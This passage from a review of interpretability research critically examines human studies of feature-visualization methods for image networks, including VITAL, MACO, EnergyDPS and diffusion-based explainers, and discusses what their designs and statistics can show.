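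VITAL did best in all three tasks. For the last one, the researchers used a language network to measure how close each description was in meaning to the category's name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. Even VITAL's least successful images had similarities of around 0.5, compared with around 0.25 for the others.

These tasks measure whether people can recognize what an image shows and whether it looks like certain photographs. An image can pass both tests without containing accurate information about the unit. People would probably describe an ordinary photograph of an espresso accurately and rate it highly for the word "espresso", even though nobody had searched for an image that activates the espresso unit. The same limitation applies to people's ratings of images made with diffusion models.

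The comparison with photographs also favors VITAL by design, because participants rated how well its images matched the same kind of photographs the method uses as references. A high rating shows that the images resemble those photographs, but not that the matching content causes the unit's response.

The researchers added a smaller prediction test, with 42 participants and partly covered images. It used four output units and nine hidden units of ResNet-50.

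| Method | Correct, output units | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| *Feature Visualization* | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion is another method that uses statistics of a network's features, but it makes images only for output units.

The ranking supports VITAL, but the differences are based on few answers. For the hidden units, the percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120 were right with VITAL, 112 with MACO and 110 with the older method. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap of eight or more answers, like the one between VITAL and MACO, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For the output units, the percentages are consistent with only 42 answers per method, and VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers.

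Accuracy was also surprisingly high for every method. With the older method, people were 87% accurate for hidden units in this test, but only about 67% accurate in the original experiment with covered photographs. The images or units in this test were probably easier, and people might have done well without any references. Görgün and colleagues report no condition that would show whether they could.

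The studies therefore differ in what they can establish.

| Study | What participants did | Type of unit | Separate condition with photographs? | Condition without references? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Predicted | Hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Predicted the effect of covering | Hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | Predicted | Hidden | Yes | No |
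| Fel and colleagues | Predicted the effect of covering | Output | No | Yes |
| Görgün and colleagues, main study | Rated and described | Both | No | No |
| Görgün and colleagues, smaller test | Predicted the effect of covering | Both | No | No |

The newer methods did better in studies that left out photographs as references. In the studies that included photographs, synthetic images never clearly beat them. MACO or VITAL might beat photographs, but neither experiment could have shown this because neither included photographs for comparison.

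### Vision transformers in 2026

The most recent large study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw in the forced-choice task. The researchers suspected that people sometimes find the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images include corn and one of the two choices shows corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects.

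To test this, they kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. These should have taught people almost nothing about what excites the unit, but people were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

These baselines can change how networks compare. Accuracy with proper references was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret. But the transformer had the larger gain over its own baseline, about 26 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

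People who answer by elimination still learn something about a unit's selectivity, namely what it does not respond to. But some of their accuracy then comes from the weakly activating references. This cannot fully explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

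Colin and colleagues therefore used two tasks that didn't ask participants to choose between two options. In one, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering features from six vision transformers. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's final internal representation.

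In both tasks, every participant saw the same three kinds of reference for a feature:

- one synthetic image made with MACO
- nine photographs that strongly activate the feature
- a heat map for each photograph, showing where the feature responds

The researchers scored each click using a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the average. The score is

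50 · p/m if p is below m, and 50 + 50 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels have values below the average, and the participant clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 88% of the others. The score is 50 + 50 · 0.18/0.30 = 80. A click on a pixel of average value scores 50, which the researchers treat as chance.

The table gives each network's median click score and two results from the description task. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

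| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labeled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labeled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are general-purpose networks trained on large collections of images without fixed category labels. People understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, which is similar in size. As in the 2023 study, better performance on standard tasks did not make a network's features easier to understand. People did better on networks whose features respond in small, well-defined regions, though this pattern is based on only six networks.

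The confidence ratings are another reason not to rely on people's impressions of a visualization. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their click scores and agreement were lowest for that network.

People can evidently learn where many features respond in a modern network. However, the study doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed, because nobody saw the photographs and heat maps without it. The earlier test with covered photographs gives little reason to expect a large contribution, since photographs mixed with synthetic images worked no better than photographs alone, but those synthetic images were the older *Feature Visualization* ones. Measuring MACO's contribution would require a second group that sees only the same photographs and heat maps.

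The heat maps may also have made the click task easier, because they show which part of each photograph matters. If all nine highlight a dog's eyes, a participant can click on the eyes in the new photograph without using the MACO image. Some clicks may have landed in the right place only because people tend to click on the main object.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports another matching experiment, which used only photographs. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme of a channel's activation and chose which of two other groups of 24 matched them. One group came from the same extreme and the other from the opposite extreme. This tests whether people can recognize what a channel distinguishes, but not whether a synthetic image would help them do so.

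## Have generator-made images been tested on people?

No published study appears to have tested whether people predict a unit's responses to new photographs more accurately after seeing generator-made images of it than after seeing natural exemplars. In the studies that use a generator, participants mostly judged the images themselves. Two of these studies, Augustin and colleagues' and *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), showed participants edited photographs instead of visualizations of units. *Explaining in Diffusion* uses a diffusion model to find attributes that affect a classifier's decisions.

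| Study | Participants | What they judged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 people, 2 AI models | How clearly four images share a concept | MACO, *Diffexplainer* |
| *Diffexplainer* | 100 graduate students | Resemblance to part of a photograph | A method without a generator |
| *DEXTER* | 100 crowd workers | Kind of resemblance to part of a photograph | *Diffexplainer* |
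| Augustin and colleagues | 30 volunteers | Quality of edited photographs | An older editing method |
| *Explaining in Diffusion* | 50 and 35 crowd workers | Quality of edits, and how well they explain attributes | Heat maps and another editing method |

None of these studies used natural exemplars as the alternative.

### Clarity and agreement

Zhou and colleagues tested images of 100 learned features of DINOv3. For each feature and method, they arranged four images in a grid without the method's name. Raters briefly described what the four images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (could not really see a shared concept) through 2 (a vague hint of one) and 3 (reasonably visible) to 4 (very clear).

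The paper gives average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for *Diffexplainer* and 1.92 for MACO. The individual scores in its appendix give slightly different averages.

| Rater | EnergyDPS | *Diffexplainer* | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 1.77 | 2.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 2.24 | 1.02 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Average of the four people | 2.88 | 1.79 | 2.02 |
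| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 1.90 | 2.57 |

The published averages fit the first three people only. Including the fourth puts MACO ahead of *Diffexplainer*.

All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, well ahead of *Diffexplainer*. EnergyDPS's large lead over MACO comes mostly from Person 3, who gave MACO an average of 1.02, which means a score of 1 for at least 98 of the 100 features. For the other three people, the lead averages only 0.30. The raters may also have recognized MACO's images by their style, even without the name. Visually informative images earn higher scores on the scale, so a sharper picture could score higher even if it showed the same concept.

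An average of 2.88 is just below "reasonably visible", so many features remained unclear. In a related test of EnergyDPS images, GPT-5.4 gave 74 of 100 features a score of 3 or 4. The other 26 scored lower, which means at most a vague hint of a shared concept.

To measure agreement, the researchers used CLIP to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated how widely the descriptions of a feature varied, giving more weight to descriptions that came with a higher clarity score. The variance, which is lower when descriptions agree more, was 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, 0.2643 for *Diffexplainer* and 0.2917 for MACO.

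These differences are small. If the lists all have length 1 and we ignore the weights, the variances correspond to average similarities of about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65 between two raters' descriptions, where 1 means identical. The paper gives no figure for descriptions of unrelated features, so we can't tell how much agreement 0.70 represents. Vague descriptions such as "an animal" would also raise the similarity.

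The four people found MACO's images clearer on average than *Diffexplainer*'s, but the descriptions of MACO's images varied more.

### Resemblance to part of a photograph

In the *Diffexplainer* study, graduate students in computer science rated how strongly synthetic images resembled highlighted parts of real photographs, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). The highlights marked the parts that mattered to a feature of a robustly trained ResNet-50. *Diffexplainer*'s images averaged 3.08. Images from feature attack, which changes a photograph directly to raise the feature's activation, averaged 2.40. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

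This is a better test than rating clarity alone, because the photographs and highlighted regions do not come from the generator. But 3.08 is only about the middle of the scale, and, as the paper points out, a highlighted region often contains several things. The comparison also lacks ordinary pictures from the same diffusion model. In one example, two features of the marmot category responded to rocks, and the generated images showed rocks. A picture made from the word "marmot" alone might also contain rocks and receive a similar rating, even without a search for an image that activates the feature.

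In the *DEXTER* study, each worker saw 15 generated images, each next to a photograph with a highlighted region. The workers chose what the two had in common: shape, color, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or nothing. They chose meaning, context or "several" more often for *DEXTER*'s images, and shape, color or texture more often for *Diffexplainer*'s. They chose "nothing" less often for *DEXTER*'s images.

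The overall difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant (χ² = 15.36, p = 0.032) but probably small. If the test included all 1,500 answers, the strength of the association is √(15.36/1,500), or about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also unclear which pattern of answers is better. For a feature that responds to a texture, an image that matches the texture would be more faithful than one that matches the object's meaning.

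The same workers also rated the written bias reports described earlier, and the question stated whether the classifier was biased. A language model given the same instructions rated the reports an average of 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the workers. For the report on the younger age group in the balanced classifier, the averages were 4.80 for the model and 3.89 for the workers. These differences are a reason not to substitute AI raters for people.

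*DEXTER* comes closer to testing predictions, though its experiment had no human participants. The researchers took visual cues from the reports on 30 ImageNet categories, added them to plain prompts, and generated 100 new images per prompt. The share of images that the classifier assigned to the intended category rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. It rose for 20 categories, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. Adding ice hockey players to the hockey puck prompt raised the share from 0% to 79%, while adding people in dark clothing and sunglasses to the rifle prompt lowered it from 85% to 68%.

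A wrong explanation can fail this test, however convincing it sounds. But the test images also came from a diffusion model, so the words added to the prompt may have changed more than the cue they named. For example, asking for hockey players also adds ice, sticks and a rink.

### Edited photographs

Augustin and colleagues asked volunteers to judge photographs edited so that a classifier would assign them to a chosen new category. They did not test their visualizations of single units this way. Each volunteer judged up to 30 pairs of edits, with one edit in each pair made by their method and the other by an older diffusion method. Each pair appeared next to the original photograph and four training photographs of the new category.

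| Judgment | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| The edited image is realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| It shows meaningful features of the new category | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| It changes mainly the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| It is the better of the two | 59.5% | 18.1% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, the volunteers rated the two edits equal.

The researchers had left out pairs in which either method failed to reach a classifier confidence of 0.8, so the volunteers judged only successful edits and did not have to predict whether an edit would succeed. We can't tell from their ratings whether the visible change or a less noticeable one caused the classifier's new decision.

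In the first study in *Explaining in Diffusion*, 50 people compared images of faces and birds before and after an edit, and judged whether the intended attribute had appeared without other changes. In the second, 35 people compared the paper's method with heat maps and with StylEx, another editing method. The paper's method explained the edited attributes significantly better than both. Both studies have the limitation described above, because participants did not predict the classifier's response to new photographs.

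### A clear picture of the wrong thing

Suppose a unit responds to curved brown edges. The generator was trained on many photographs of birds, so it most easily draws such an edge as the back of a brown bird. All four images in the grid show a convincing bird, and every rater writes "bird" and gives the images a score of 4. Clarity and agreement are perfect, and the images activate the unit strongly, but the raters are wrong about what the unit responds to.

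Photographs they have not seen yet can reveal the mistake. The activations below are invented.

| New photograph | Activation | Prediction from "bird" | Prediction from "curved brown edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sparrow | 9 | High | High |
| Brown clay jug | 8 | Low | High |
| White dove | 1 | High | Low |
| Blank wall | 0 | Low | Low |

If we count "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, the correlation between prediction and activation is 0.12 for "bird" and 0.99 for "curved brown edge". This correlation measures how well each description predicts activation, which we can't establish from clarity or agreement. If the test included only the sparrow and the wall, both descriptions would predict perfectly. We need the jug and the dove to see that "bird" is wrong, because each has only one of the two features.

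A researcher who does not know the right answer can still find such photographs by treating the raters' description as a hypothesis. They can search a large collection for birds that activate the unit weakly and other things that activate it strongly. If the unit is a bird detector, both groups should be small.

It is better to use real photographs for this test, because generated images can activate a network differently, as Sen Sarma and colleagues found.

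Casper and colleagues also warn that a network may respond to a hidden pattern in a synthetic image instead of to what people recognize in it. Their study of planted triggers comes closest to testing people on a question with a known right answer. For each trigger and method, they made 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They then measured how much these images helped people find the trigger, which a clear picture of the wrong object would not do.

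Some of these triggers resemble associations that a network might learn by itself. For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas, but did so for only 30.8% of the test photographs with one. The smiley face trigger worked 95.8% of the time. The study is only indirect evidence about full images generated for hidden units, because its best method makes patches. Finding a trigger is also easier than predicting a unit's activation across many photographs.

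### How far other results can stand in

The best available substitute for tests of generator-made images is the set of prediction experiments on visualizations made without a generator, but only some of their results are likely to apply to generator-made images. When the test photographs produced slightly less extreme activations, people who had seen synthetic images did little better than chance. Generator-made images probably share this weakness, because they usually show only what activates a unit most.

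The size of the photographs' advantage is less likely to carry over to generated images. They look more like the test photographs than the older synthetic images do, which might raise people's scores in the forced-choice task without helping them understand the unit better.

Fel and colleagues found that MACO's images help people predict a unit's response, and Zhou and colleagues found that EnergyDPS images are clearer than MACO's. These results don't show that EnergyDPS images would help people more, because the prediction test used output units for categories such as llama and broccoli, while the clarity ratings were for hidden features that often have no name. Clearer images also don't guarantee better predictions, just as people's confidence about DINOv2's features did not match their accuracy.

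*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a task that researchers could adapt to test generated images directly. Its 21 initial participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a learned feature, marked with the activation of each region, and described what the feature responds to. They then estimated the feature's activations for ten photographs, giving 16 scores for each. Five of these photographs activated the feature strongly, and five were chosen at random. The study used only two features, one for leafless branches and one for water.

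In an adapted version, one group would learn from photographs and another from generated images. A third group could see pictures that the same generator made without any search for the unit, to show how much people can guess from typical content. The ten test photographs should include cases like the jug and the dove.

The original researchers removed participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. A comparison of visualization methods would have to include these participants, because images have failed if they leave people with no idea what a unit responds to.

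Such a comparison would also need many more answers than the existing clarity study collected. If each answer is either right or wrong, reliably distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 900 independent answers per group. Four people each judging 100 features give only 400 answers.
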